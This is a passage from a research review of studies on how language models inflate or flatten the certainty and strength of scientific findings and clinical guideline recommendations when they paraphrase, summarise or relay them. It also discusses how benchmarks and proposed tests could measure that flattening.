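Belem and colleagues imitated advice that passes through several versions by having each of their five main models paraphrase a sentence, then repeatedly paraphrase the result, for five rounds in total. They compared every version with the original.

With scientific findings, most of the change happened in the first round and the rates then levelled off, but radiology sentences kept becoming more certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 had inflated 20% of the radiology sentences after one round and 40% after five, and across models the share rose by 13 to 20 percentage points. Deflation stayed below 15% for every model except Llama. In the two models whose sequences the researchers examined individually, a radiology sentence that had become more certain than its source rarely went back.

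Hedges often disappeared gradually. In one sequence, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became a statement that they "may be present", and then that they "are present". A reader who compared each version only with the one before it might accept the first change and miss how much more certain the claim sounded by the end.

The radiology sentences had about three times as many hedges per 100 words as the scientific findings, so the models had more hedges to remove or weaken. This may explain some of the difference. Half of the radiology sentences were chosen because they had hedges, so a typical radiology report would probably lose less certainty information in total.

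The experiment differs from how guidance is passed on in practice, because each model worked only from its own output, whereas the writer of a leaflet can check the original guideline. A chain that mixes people and several models might lose hedges faster or slower. Belem and colleagues know of no comparable experiment in which people repeatedly rewrote a text with instructions to preserve its meaning. A chatbot that answers from the panel's own document avoids any added certainty that has built up in summaries of it.

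### Larger and newer models

Most of the models in these studies were small or are now old, so better ones may not make the same mistakes. Belem and colleagues tested larger models from three companies on two tasks. The table shows inflation and deflation separately, with deflation calculated by subtracting inflation from all changes.

| Model | News rewriting: inflated | News rewriting: deflated | Radiology paraphrase: inflated | Radiology paraphrase: deflated |
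|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 23.2% | 21.1% | 20.8% | 5.0% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 15.1% | 24.4% | 9.8% | 1.3% |
| gpt-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6% | 25.2% | 19.9% | 9.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 26.7% | 11.4% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6% | 26.7% | 14.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

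Larger models also changed the certainty of claims, though not always in the same way as smaller ones. In news rewriting, the larger Claude models inflated certainty less often than the smallest one, while the two Gemini models inflated it about equally often. The smallest GPT model mostly inflated certainty. The largest changed it about as often, but made findings less certain twice as often as more certain. In radiology, all the models mostly inflated certainty except Claude Sonnet 4.6, which deflated more sentences than it inflated. No company's radiology results improved steadily with size.

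These results weaken any general claim that language models push text towards certainty. Because the bias depends on the model and the task, a hospital that wanted to use a model to relay guidelines would have to test that model on the hospital's own material. The model with the lowest rates, gpt-5.4-mini, was also the judge and might have favoured its own writing. One of the older scorers also gave it the lowest rates on both tasks, so favouritism probably doesn't fully explain them.

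Peters and Chin-Yee were more pessimistic about progress because most of the newer models they tested in March 2025 generalised more than the older ones they had first chosen in early 2024. But they compared models from different companies through different interfaces, so age was not the only difference. Their study also predates every larger model in the table above.

There is little evidence on how broadly newer models generalise. Grawitch ran the study's three prompts on the study's own paper, using ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that the generalisations did not reliably appear. Grawitch calls the test anecdotal, and one article is far too few to show that the problem has gone.

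Peters and colleagues asked people and models to choose the best wording for a statistically significant finding with a medium-sized effect. ChatGPT-5 chose the unhedged "XYZ is an effective treatment" 52% of the time, compared with 6% of people. One of its explanations was that hedging "can dilute the message" for readers who are not experts. Most people (64%) preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the same wording 56% of the time. Choosing a sentence from a list is a different task from summarising a paper, so these percentages do not predict how often either model would drop a hedge in a summary.

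Belem and colleagues ran their experiments between March and May 2026, and the companies have released newer models since. None of these studies shows how the newer models behave.

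## Whether models can tell strong from weak when asked

Language models can usually put recommendations in the right order of strength when the wording gives the grade away. Most do much worse when they have to judge for themselves how well supported a claim is. Someone who asks whether a model can tell strong from weak could have any of three abilities in mind:

- Reading a grade means working out from the panel's words whether a recommendation is strong or conditional.
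- Knowing the support for a claim means judging how good the evidence behind it is when the text doesn't say.
- Setting a grade means weighing the evidence and deciding how firmly to recommend an action, as a panel does.

A model that summarises a guideline only needs to read the strength of each recommendation, because the panel has already graded it. A chatbot that answers from memory has to rely on what it knows. Even a model that recognises a recommendation as weak can still present it as definitive advice, which is the concern of *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses*.

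### Reading a grade from the wording

Wang and Chen came closest to directly testing whether models can tell strong recommendations from weak ones. They collected 2,581 American Heart Association recommendations and had a model, apparently GPT-4o-mini, rate the strength of each from 1 to 5. The ratings averaged above 4.0 for Class 1, just under 4.0 for Class 2a and about 3.6 for Class 2b. Class 3, which covers treatments that have no benefit or cause harm, also averaged above 4.0, which makes sense because a recommendation against a treatment can also be strong.

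Wang and Chen emphasise that the average scores are in the right order. But the averages for the firmest and weakest classes are only about half a point apart, and even Class 2b scored above the middle of the scale. Classes with averages this close can overlap a lot. Suppose the model gave a 4 to every Class 2a recommendation and to 60% of those in Class 2b, and a 3 to the rest. The averages would be 4.0 and 3.6, but a reader could infer little from a 4 about which class a recommendation belonged to.

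The wording of the recommendations also gave the model clues to their grades. In the example that Wang and Chen print, a type of heart scan "is reasonable" for certain patients with acute chest pain, which is the association's set phrase for Class 2a. Panels use set phrases so that readers can recognise the grade, so a model can legitimately rely on them. One German guideline, *S3 Guideline for the treatment of psoriasis vulgaris, adapted from EuroGuiDerm*, prints a key to its phrases. But a simple program that searched for such phrases could also sort the recommendations. To test whether the model did more than that, researchers could rewrite the same recommendations in another body's phrases and check whether the ratings stay the same.

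Wang and Chen also asked GPT-4o-mini whether evidence supported each recommendation, and it answered correctly 94% of the time. Their reported precision and recall imply that the right answer was nearly always "yes", so this accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. The errors are more informative, because 115 of the 158 concerned Class 2b recommendations and almost none concerned Class 1 or Class 3. The model evidently responded differently to the weakest endorsements, either because it had learned that the evidence was thin or because "may be considered" sounds lukewarm.

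Du and colleagues marked each answer right or wrong, which is more informative than an average, but they tested diagnoses, not recommendations. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 500 snippets of hospital text, 100 for each of five levels of certainty defined in the prompt. The model had to quote the phrase that showed how certain the diagnosis was, then name the level. It chose the right level 78.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It did best with firm denials and worst with "possible".

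In a harder version, the model labelled two to five snippets at once and ranked them by certainty. It got the full order right for 86% of the pairs but only 48% of the groups of five, where a random order would be right about once in 120 tries. The score dropped mainly because larger groups gave the model more chances to make a mistake, since it labelled individual snippets as accurately in large groups as in small ones. Seeing several levels together even helped it separate "probable" from "possible". If the same is true of grades, a model may read a recommendation more accurately when it has both strong and conditional examples to compare.

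### How obligation words sway a model

Models can give obligation words too much weight. In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) took everyday sentences that describe no duty and asked models whether each one was deontic, meaning that it expressed an obligation. They then added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to" and asked again. The share that GPT-4o called deontic rose from 2% to 98%. It rose to between 86% and 96% for four of the five other models compared, and to 54% for the fifth, Llama 3.1 8B.

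"Should" had nearly as much effect as "must". On average, the models answered "yes" for 86% of the everyday sentences with "must", 83% with "ought to", 79% with "should" and 64% with "have to". "Have to" had the smallest effect although it is usually about as firm as "must", which doesn't fit Park and colleagues' suggestion that the effect follows the strength of the words.

The researchers also asked people and GPT-4o to rate sentences from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation). Some sentences described real duties, such as those of a parent.

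| Type of sentence | Obligation word | People's mean rating | GPT-4o's mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday, no duty | Absent | 1.90 | 0.10 |
| Everyday, no duty | Present | 3.33 | 4.90 |
| Real duty | Absent | 3.11 | 0.30 |
| Real duty | Present | 4.17 | 4.95 |

People considered both the situation and the word, while GPT-4o's ratings depended almost entirely on the word. A model that reads a guideline summary in which "we suggest" has become "you should" may therefore treat the advice as a full obligation. A model may also underrate a strong recommendation that has no obligation word, such as NICE's "Offer".

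However, the wording of the question may explain part of the result, because a linguist could reasonably call any sentence with "should" deontic, even if it only advises someone to carry an umbrella. When Park and colleagues asked whether a sentence "mandates compliance in all cases", GPT-4o and two other models answered yes for almost none of the everyday sentences, with or without an obligation word. With four worked examples in the prompt, the average share of everyday sentences that models labelled deontic fell from 88% to 41%, and to 28% when the prompt also asked for reasoning. The models still identified about 95% of the real duties. A precise question therefore removes much of the bias, at least in these models, which date from 2025 or earlier. The study did not include "suggest" or "may consider", so it did not test whether models confuse conditional recommendations with strong ones.

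### Knowing how well supported a claim is

Wang and Chen also tested models on questions drawn from Cochrane reviews, which are systematic reviews of medical research. The models saw only the question, for example whether a drug reduces deaths, and had to answer it and rate the quality of the evidence on a five-level scale. GPT-4o-mini gave the right rating 32% of the time and GPT-5 39%. In 1,054 cases the review had found too little evidence to answer the question. GPT-4o-mini answered "yes" in 622 of these cases, and GPT-5 recognised the lack of evidence in only 37% of them.

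Much of this failure comes from missing information. With the review's abstract, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on whether the treatment worked rose from 60% to 92%, and GPT-5's rose from 68% to an estimated 93%. The answer key has flaws, because another model, GPT-4o, wrote it from the abstracts. Human reviewers agreed with 85% of the sample they checked and noticed that GPT-4o sometimes played down uncertainty.

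A model might also have information about the evidence that it does not state. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, looked for it in 22 open-weight models, whose inner workings anyone can inspect. The test material came from 20,611 short medical claims, each graded high, moderate, low or very low. In one test, each model was asked to state the grade.

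The other test used a linear probe. As a model processes a sentence, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. A linear probe is a formula that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Tayebi Arasteh found the weights that best predicted the grades of some of the claims, then tested the formula on claims not used to choose the weights. If the predictions are better than chance, the numbers contain information related to the grade, regardless of how the model answers when asked.

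The main measure of success was AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen claim with a certain grade higher than a randomly chosen claim without it. A score of 50 is chance, and 100 is perfect. Averaged over the four grades, the median model reached 71.8, so the probe recovered some information but was far from reliable.

The grades that the models stated were right about 22% of the time, slightly less often than random guessing (25%). The probe was right 47% of the time, but always answering "low" would have done better, because 49% of the test claims had that grade. Correlations give a fairer comparison. The stated grades had almost no correlation with the assigned ones (−0.03), while the probe's scores had a modest one (0.34). The results for stated grades exclude six models because they gave nearly the same answer every time or ignored the required format.

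These results seem to support the view that models know the difference between strong and weak but do not keep it. Tayebi Arasteh's further checks make that interpretation doubtful:

- A classifier that used only the words and letter sequences in each claim reached an AUROC of 78.9, higher than any model's probe, and adding the model's internal numbers did not improve it.
- A probe that learned from two grading systems and then faced a third scored 52.0, about the same as chance.
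- The probe worked best on the smallest model, which is not what one would expect if it were detecting medical understanding.
- Shifting a model's internal numbers towards a higher grade changed the certainty it expressed no more than shifting them in a random direction did.

Tayebi Arasteh accepts that the signal comes largely from the vocabulary of the claims. Certain words are typical of certain sources, and the sources differ in their grades, so the probe may have learned to identify where a claim came from.

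The grades are also hard to interpret because they combine different kinds of sources. About 96% of the graded claims came from a database of single trials, and their grades reflect only how each trial's risk of bias compared with that of the others. Another 122 claims came from the USPSTF, which gives a D when it recommends against a service and an I when it makes no recommendation. The study converted both to "very low", so a model that distinguished between them would lose marks.

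Most importantly, the claims contained no grade for a model to relay. Tayebi Arasteh built the Task Force claims from only the topic and the type of service, to keep the grade out of the wording. Most of the other claims gave the findings of a single trial in one sentence, and a doctor could not judge from that sentence how well the trial was run either. The study gives good reason not to ask these models to supply a missing grade, but it provides little evidence about whether they would pass on the words "conditional recommendation" from a guideline they were given.

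Two newer models did much better in a narrower test. Lu, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Guideline Knowledge Alignment of Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, turned 38 recommendations about a laser operation for short-sightedness into questions. They asked GPT-5.5 Instant and DeepSeek-V4 each question three times and compared the models' scores, from −2 to +2, with the guideline's. GPT-5.5 Instant reached 0.88 and DeepSeek-V4 0.74 on a measure where 1 means perfect agreement.

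This task was easier than grading a bare claim. The questions restated the panel's advice, for instance by asking whether a particular plan for slow recovery of vision was appropriate, and the models may have had access to the guideline through training or online. The scale also combines direction with strength, so a model could score fairly high by identifying what the panel favoured and opposed, even if it often confused strong recommendations with weak ones.

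Every mismatch made the advice weaker than the guideline's, which Lu and colleagues describe as the conservative direction. GPT-5.5 Instant gave the plan for slow recovery a +1 instead of a +2, citing little evidence for one part of it. But DeepSeek-V4 gave a −1 to a statement the guideline had scored +1, after a disagreement about how to calculate how much of the cornea the operation alters. That is hard to call conservative, because it reverses the panel's position. Lu and colleagues make the better point that a reference tool should reproduce the guideline even when revising it would be reasonable.

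### Setting a grade from evidence

Some researchers want models to help panels write recommendations. *GUIDE* (2026) describes a way for people and AI to update guidelines together, including assessing evidence with GRADE and preparing the material a panel uses to reach a recommendation. In an earlier feasibility study, *From Evidence to Recommendations With Large Language Models* (2025), Zhao, Xia and colleagues gave five models the evidence behind published health and lifestyle recommendations. The average consistency of the models' draft recommendations ranged from 50% to 91.7%, but all five models, including ChatGPT-3.5, are now well out of date.

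In a more recent trial run, described in *Lessons Learned From AI-Assisted Guideline Generation in Parastomal Hernia Repair*, Śmietański, Zamkowski and Tyszka (2026) asked GPT-5.1 to answer the nine questions in the European Hernia Society's 2017 guideline and to label each recommendation strong or weak. A parastomal hernia is a bulge beside a stoma, an opening that surgeons make in the abdomen so that waste can leave the body. The researchers uploaded 52 clinical papers to match the evidence behind the guideline, along with guidance on GRADE.

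The researchers counted full or almost full agreement between the model and the panel on six of the nine topics, though they marked four topics as only partial matches in their detailed comparison. Agreement was best where there were randomised trials. Both the panel and the model strongly recommended a preventive synthetic mesh for patients having a planned, permanent stoma at the end of the large bowel.

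The model gave advice more readily than the panel when the evidence was poor. The panel made no recommendation on whether patients with few symptoms should wait before having surgery, or on whether keyhole surgery is better than open surgery. The model issued a weak recommendation for waiting and another for considering keyhole surgery in suitable patients. A reader would wrongly take these as signs that the experts favored waiting and keyhole surgery.

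In one case the model went much further and made a strong recommendation against repair with a certain type of collagen mesh, because one long-term series of patients had a very high recurrence rate. GRADE allows strong recommendations on such weak evidence only in special circumstances. Śmietański and colleagues concede that the advice was arguably too assertive, but defend it as a cautious response to signs of harm. They also acknowledge that a model can't properly assess patients' values, costs or local feasibility, which a panel has to weigh before choosing a grade.

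Even the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model had the society's guideline in the same session and could have drawn on its conclusions, although the researchers told it not to simply copy them. The researchers also ran the exercise only once, and two of them judged the matches. The disagreements are more informative, because the model made them with the panel's answers available.

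In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test without showing models the experts' conclusions. They wrote 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews and gave 24 models the studies the reviewers had used. For each question, the model had to choose one of five answers about a treatment's effect on an outcome: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or too little data. The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers 62.4% of the time.

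Models did worst when the right answer was that the effect was uncertain. They rarely chose that answer and often confused it with "no difference", which is itself a finding. One question asked whether daily testing for COVID-19 led to more infections than sending pupils' and staff members' contacts home for 10 days. The reviewers called the effect uncertain because many test results were missing and the estimate was imprecise. All 24 models got it wrong, and DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference" without mentioning either problem.

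The models could report what studies found but struggled to discount weak ones. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study pointed to the reviewers' conclusion, and 41% of the time when none did. When Polzak and colleagues told the models to describe each study's design and grade its evidence before answering, accuracy still depended on how certain the evidence was, and DeepSeek V3's overall score fell by nearly 20 percentage points. The test measures certainty of evidence, not strength of recommendation, but certainty is one of the four factors that determine a grade, so a model that misjudges it will often grade recommendations from a wrong premise.

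These models were less sceptical than the experts, whereas those in the eye surgery test were more sceptical than the panel. The tasks may explain the difference. Lu and colleagues asked models to assess advice that someone else had already given, which invites criticism, while Polzak and colleagues asked them to reach a conclusion, which discourages them from answering that nobody knows. The models were also about a year apart, which could also explain the difference. Only a study that gave the same models both tasks could separate the two explanations.

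## What happens to strength when a model relays a guideline

When GPT-5.2 answered questions about cases covered by weak recommendations, it nearly always gave the panel's advice but made it sound too firm about two-thirds of the time. Marcello Maida and colleagues found this in *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses* by comparing each recommendation's grade with the wording of the model's answer. The study is small, and the model had to find the guidelines itself. Other studies gave models the panel's text but provide less evidence about strength.

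### A direct test on bowel guidelines

Maida and colleagues took all 59 recommendations from four European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy guidelines on removing bowel polyps and following up people at risk of bowel cancer. For each recommendation, they invented a short case and asked GPT-5.2 for "the most appropriate management approach" under current guidelines. Three specialists scored every answer separately on whether its content matched the recommendation and whether its wording suited the recommendation's strength and evidence. An answer that used "should" or "must" for a weak recommendation failed on wording.

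| Recommendations | Number | Content matched | Wording suited the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 44 | 40 | 38 |
| Weak | 15 | 14 | 5 |

An ordinary accuracy test would have shown no problem with the weak recommendations, since the model got the content right in 14 of 15 cases. With only 15 cases, the true failure rate for wording could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 85%.

The wording score combines strength with quality of evidence, so an answer could fail because of either. The subgroups suggest that strength was the main problem. Ten of the strong recommendations rested on low-quality evidence, and the answers for seven or eight of them passed (the published counts disagree by one). If low-quality evidence had caused most of the failures, more of these answers should have failed.

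The specialists knew the grade of each recommendation when they scored the answers. Maida and colleagues argue that the comparison required this, but a rater who knows that a recommendation is weak may be quicker to notice a "should". The question may also have encouraged firm wording, because someone who asks for the most appropriate approach expects one answer. And since the researchers did not supply the guidelines, the model may have lacked information about some of the grades.

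A second prompt makes ignorance a less likely explanation. The researchers repeated the questions but told the model to consider the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence, and to word its answer accordingly. The wording then suited the grade in 56 of 59 answers, so at least 12 of the 15 weak recommendations and 41 of the 44 strong ones must have been worded suitably. The model therefore did not hedge everything, provided that the specialists penalised excess caution as well as excess firmness. It could apparently find or guess most of the grades, but had not expressed them until prompted.

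Consistent with this, an older paper, *ChatGPT fails challenging the recent ESCMID brain abscess guideline*, reports that when ChatGPT was asked to grade its own recommendations, it gave a strength similar to the European panel's on seven of nine questions, though few patients would think to ask for a grade.

### Working from the panel's text

A model given passages from a guideline can still lose part of a recommendation. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, collected 1,709 changes between successive versions of clinical guidelines. For each change, they gave a model the old recommendation and supporting passages from the new guideline, and asked it to write the updated recommendation. GPT-5 then judged whether the answer reflected the change at all and whether it included every clinically important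 part, including the strength.

The best of the 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, reflected the change in 98.0% of its answers but included all of it in only 77.9%. The 11 open-weight models included all of it in 51% to 68% of their answers. Many of the incomplete answers were still safe to follow. Two physicians reviewed 300 answers from Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and found 144 incomplete, of which 61 were clinically wrong. The physicians were slightly stricter than GPT-5, which suggests the automatic scores are a little generous.

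In 149 of the changes, the panel had altered the strength of a recommendation or the certainty behind it. Zeng and colleagues give separate results for this group for only one model, Qwen3-4B. It kept outdated guidance in 10.7% of these answers, compared with 3.0% when the panel had added a new recommendation. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as text length.

The model seems to have had trouble with edits to existing advice in general, not just with changes of strength. The rate was about as high when the panel had widened (10.6%) or narrowed (9.2%) the group of patients covered. Comparing changes of strength with new recommendations makes the changes look unusually difficult, because a new recommendation has no earlier version for the model to repeat.

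The study also does not establish whether the errors made advice firmer. A model that relays an outdated version of a recommendation overstates its strength if the panel has since downgraded it from strong to conditional, and understates it if the panel has upgraded it. Zeng and colleagues do not report how many errors went each way, and they count changes in strength and certainty together. Their results show that models can relay a guideline inaccurately even when given the source, but not that they tend to overstate its strength.

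### Rewriting a guideline for clarity

Hospitals might also use a model to make a guideline easier to read. In *Improving the Understandability of Clinical Guidelines*, Jones and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 rewrite 20 guidelines from the Injectable Medicines Guide, which nurses in the British health service use to prepare and give injections. They prompted the model to improve clarity without altering the content. Three intensive care pharmacists compared the original and rewritten versions of 153 subsections. At least one pharmacist found an omission in 30 subsections (20%), a change of meaning in 18 (12%) and an addition in 7 (5%).

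The researchers caused some of the omissions themselves by mistakenly telling the model, in one prompt, to remove the sizes of infusion bags. The three pharmacists also disagreed about many of the problems. They all found an omission in the same eight subsections, but they never all saw a change of meaning in the same subsection.

Jones and colleagues did not count obligation words, so their study cannot show whether "must" became "should" or the reverse. Two of the problems that the pharmacists described are related to this question. One rewording expressed more certainty than the original by making a possible side effect sound probable. Another weakened a safety warning, which may have made the advice less binding.

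As with Du and colleagues' hospital documents, the rewritten guidelines could score high for similarity and still contain serious errors. All 20 scored between 0.88 and 0.96 out of 1 on BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity, although one had changed "hypotension" (low blood pressure) to "hypertension" (high blood pressure). Replacing "can consider" with "should" is just as small a change to the text, so a high similarity score would be weak evidence that a rewrite had kept the strength of a recommendation.

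In their commentary *Beyond GPT-4*, Nelson and Wright (2026) reply that GPT-4 dates from March 2023 and that the same model had to both edit and check. In newer systems, one model can edit while another looks for omissions and errors. This may well help, but Nelson and Wright don't test it. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both much newer than GPT-4, still lost information in the studies by Maida, Zeng and their colleagues, though neither had a second model to check its work.

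Nelson and Wright call the injection guidelines a "relatively favorable use case" because they consist of procedures with clear right answers. Guidelines on managing a disease must deal with gaps in the evidence and differences between patients. A model could therefore become very reliable at rewriting instructions for diluting a drug and still mishandle conditional recommendations, which the injection guidelines barely test.

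### How scoring can hide or reward flattening

CPGBench, the largest collection of graded recommendations in this research, could have tested whether models preserve strength, but its scoring ignores strength. Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) built it from 32,155 recommendations in 3,418 guidelines and describe it in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*. They used a model to extract each recommendation and its strength, where the guideline gave one. Human checkers rated 94.5% of the strength entries in a sample as fully correct.

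For every recommendation, another model wrote a conversation in which a doctor gives a patient that advice. Tan and colleagues cut the conversation off just before the advice and had eight models write the doctor's next reply. GPT-4o then decided whether the reply contained the recommendation. The adherence rate, the share of replies that did, ranged from 21.8% for Llama3-8B to 63.2% for GPT-5. The researchers report the results by region, by medical specialty and for a set of safety-critical recommendations, but not by the strength of the recommendation.

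Splitting the existing scores by recommendation strength would not show whether models preserve the difference, because GPT-4o is instructed to look only for the guideline's "essential ideas" when scoring. In one worked example from those instructions, a panel conditionally recommends braces, orthoses or taping for patients with foot or ankle problems, and a reply that advises the patient to "consider" supportive footwear or ankle braces gets full marks. "Consider" suits a conditional recommendation, but the explanation for the score mentions only that braces appear in the reply. "You must wear an ankle brace" contains the same idea and would presumably get the same score.

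The researchers compared GPT-4o's adherence scores with those of human raters and found substantial agreement (a kappa of 0.70, where 1 is perfect). But the human raters were doing the same task, so this agreement does not show that the scores capture the strength of a recommendation.

Scoring of this kind can even reward a model for treating a conditional recommendation as a strong one. Suppose the patient with the sore ankle has said that braces are unbearable. Because the recommendation is conditional, a good doctor might suggest something else, but a model that did so would score zero, while one that insisted on braces would get the point.

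When a panel recommends against a treatment, GPT-4o's instructions allow a point for any reply that does not advise it. A reply that never mentions the treatment can therefore count as adherence, although the patient learns nothing about the recommendation or its strength.

In *Curbside Chatbots*, a mental health study, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) asked 41 models what they would recommend in 19 invented cases, each described in turn by a clinician, a relative and the patient. Another model read the 35,055 answers and recorded whether each treatment was recommended, advised against, mentioned neutrally or given a mixed verdict. It counted conditional recommendations as "recommended". Here "conditional" means that the advice has a condition attached, such as trying a drug only if another one fails, and doesn't refer to a panel's grade.

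The resulting counts can overstate how strongly the models recommended a drug. In cases of generalised anxiety, for example, the models recommended each of three benzodiazepines (sedatives that can cause dependence) in 19% to 30% of the relevant answers, but rated the same drugs slightly below zero as a first choice. A keyword search explained most of this discrepancy. Of the 541 answers that mentioned a benzodiazepine, 539 included a warning about dependence, a time limit or a statement that the drug was not a first choice. For two antipsychotics in obsessive-compulsive disorder, 291 of 293 answers presented the drug as an addition to other treatment or as an option after a partial response.

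This is limited evidence against the idea that models strip the conditions from everything they say. The search looked for certain terms within a few lines of the drug's name and could not show whether the condition was the right one. The conditions were also clinical, such as "only if the first drug fails", while many conditional recommendations depend on what matters to the patient, such as "only if avoiding side effects matters less to you than relief".

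In the audit, the models advised patients and relatives to consult a professional in 95% of answers. This advice is sensible, but it can't replace a grade, because advice that appears in nearly every answer doesn't help patients identify which recommendations leave room for choice. Scoring it as a sign of caution would give credit to answers that had lost the grade completely.

### A test that would answer the question

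To measure flattening, researchers could start with 100 strong and 100 conditional recommendations from guidelines that label each one. Some guidelines also explain which wording marks each strength. The *Joint Clinical Practice Guideline on Benzodiazepine Tapering*, for instance, uses "clinicians should" for strong recommendations and "clinicians can consider" for conditional ones. Both sets should include advice for and against treatments, and evidence of high and low certainty. Otherwise, a model that changed only how certain the evidence sounded might appear to have changed the strength of the recommendation.

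The model would receive the panel's text and relay each recommendation in several forms, such as a summary for a doctor, a plain-language version for a patient and an answer to a question. People who had seen neither the original nor its grade would read each version and decide whether it presented the action as right for nearly everyone in that situation or as something many people could reasonably decline. They would separately rate how certain the evidence sounded. For comparison, other readers should do the same for the panel's own sentences and for versions by human writers.

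Counting obligation words would be easier but misleading. *The Deontic Gap* (Hart, Allred and colleagues, 2026) compared human writing with text from GPT-4o and older versions of ChatGPT. Across two large collections, the models used "should" less often than people (4.6 against 6.1 times per 10,000 words) but "must" more often (3.4 against 2.5). The models were writing freely, not relaying advice, so these are differences of style. A count of "should" might therefore make a model's summary look less firm than a person's, while a count of "must" might make it look firmer. Both counts would miss "Wear a brace", which is an order with no obligation word.

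Using a model as the judge also carries a risk. When Park and colleagues replaced obligation words such as "must" with softer verbs, including "recommend", "suggest" and "consider", the models they tested found much less obligation, even in sentences about real duties. A judge that responds the same way might treat "we recommend" as optional, although GRADE panels use it for strong recommendations. Researchers would need to check such a judge against human readers before relying on it.

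Suppose the test produced the following results. The numbers are invented.

| Original recommendation | Relay sounds firm | Relay leaves room for choice |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (100) | 95 | 5 |
| Conditional (100) | 60 | 40 |

The flattening rate is the share of conditional recommendations that sound firm after the relay:

60 ÷ 100 = 60%

The remaining difference between the two grades is

95% − 60% = 35 percentage points

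whereas a perfect relay would keep all 100 points. Researchers should report both figures. A model that hedged everything would have a flattening rate of zero, which looks excellent, but its remaining difference would also be zero because strong and conditional advice would sound the same.

In the table, 60 of the 155 relays that sound firm come from conditional recommendations. With equal numbers of strong and conditional recommendations, a patient who assumed that firm wording meant a strong recommendation would be wrong 39% of the time.

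The survey by Griebenow and colleagues gives a rough idea of the effect on treatment. Their respondents would treat an average of 88.0 out of 100 patients after a strong recommendation for a treatment and 46.4 after a weak one. If clinicians responded to the relays in the same way, the average for conditional recommendations would be

0.6 × 88.0 + 0.4 × 46.4 ≈ 71

Clinicians would therefore intend to treat about 25 more patients in every 100 under a conditional recommendation than if they had read the panel's own version. For strong recommendations, the average would fall slightly, from 88 to about 86. The gap between the grades would shrink from about 42 patients to about 15, or 35% of its original size, which matches the 35 points that remained after the relay.

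For advice against a treatment, the respondents would treat 7.3 patients after a strong recommendation and 19.0 after a weak one. With the same flattening rate, the average for conditional advice would fall from 19 to

0.6 × 7.3 + 0.4 × 19.0 ≈ 12

so about seven patients in every 100 would miss a treatment that they would otherwise have received.

These estimates assume that clinicians react to a firm-sounding relay as they would to a recommendation labelled "strong". That probably exaggerates the effect, because the survey stated each recommendation's grade, while in the earlier trial of wording most residents did not recognise strong recommendations when only the verb indicated strength. The estimates also assume that a relay which leaves room for choice works as well as the panel's original, and that models flatten typical recommendations. If models mostly flattened advice that clinicians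 already followed almost always, the effect would be smaller. Finally, clinicians in the survey reported what they intended to do, without a patient present who could object.

The 60% rate is invented too, but it is plausible, because GPT-5.2's wording was unsuitable for 10 of the 15 weak recommendations in the bowel study. A test with 100 conditional recommendations would measure the rate more precisely. If 60 of them sounded firm, the plausible range for the true rate would be about 50% to 69%.

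## Why firmness creeps in and what reduces it

Researchers have several explanations for why language models make text sound firmer than its source, but the evidence does not establish any of them for rewriting. The research on remedies is more useful, and suggests that telling a model exactly what to preserve helps, while a general request for accuracy can make the problem worse. The safest course is to have software copy the panel's wording and grade so that the model cannot change them. Most of the experiments measured certainty, not strength of recommendation.

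### Training that rewards decisive answers

After a language model has learned to predict text, its developers usually ask people to compare pairs of answers and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. If people prefer answers that sound sure, the language model learns to sound sure.

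*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), by Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues, compared models with and without this kind of training. After the training, models began to favour phrases that strengthen certainty when they answered questions. Reward models and the human ratings behind them also penalised expressions of uncertainty. But these models date from 2024 or earlier, and they were answering questions, not rewriting a text that already contained hedges. A model that overstates certainty in its own answers could still preserve the hedges in someone else's text.

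Peters and Chin-Yee offer a similar explanation for overly broad summaries. People who rate answers may mark down precise but complex ones, so models learn to make statements that seem useful to everyone. If so, they reasoned, models still in development should overgeneralise less, and they cited ChatGPT-4.5, which was a research preview when they tested it. This is weak evidence, because ChatGPT-4.5 broadened conclusions about as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a finished product, and we can't tell from the word "preview" how much training on human preferences a model has had. A better test would compare one model's rewrites of the same texts before and after that training.

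### Genre, length and belief

Models may also imitate the conventions of the kind of text they are writing. Science journalists often drop hedges, while radiologists have standard ways to express degrees of doubt. In Belem and colleagues' news task, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite used stronger verbs such as "discovered" and openings such as "Scientists have". The smallest GPT model mostly kept the original "We find" and changed certainty less often.

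Genre cannot be the whole explanation, because the models also changed certainty when they only had to paraphrase, and in news they did so more often than human journalists. If genre does play a part, patient leaflets would be risky for conditional recommendations, since they often give readers direct instructions.

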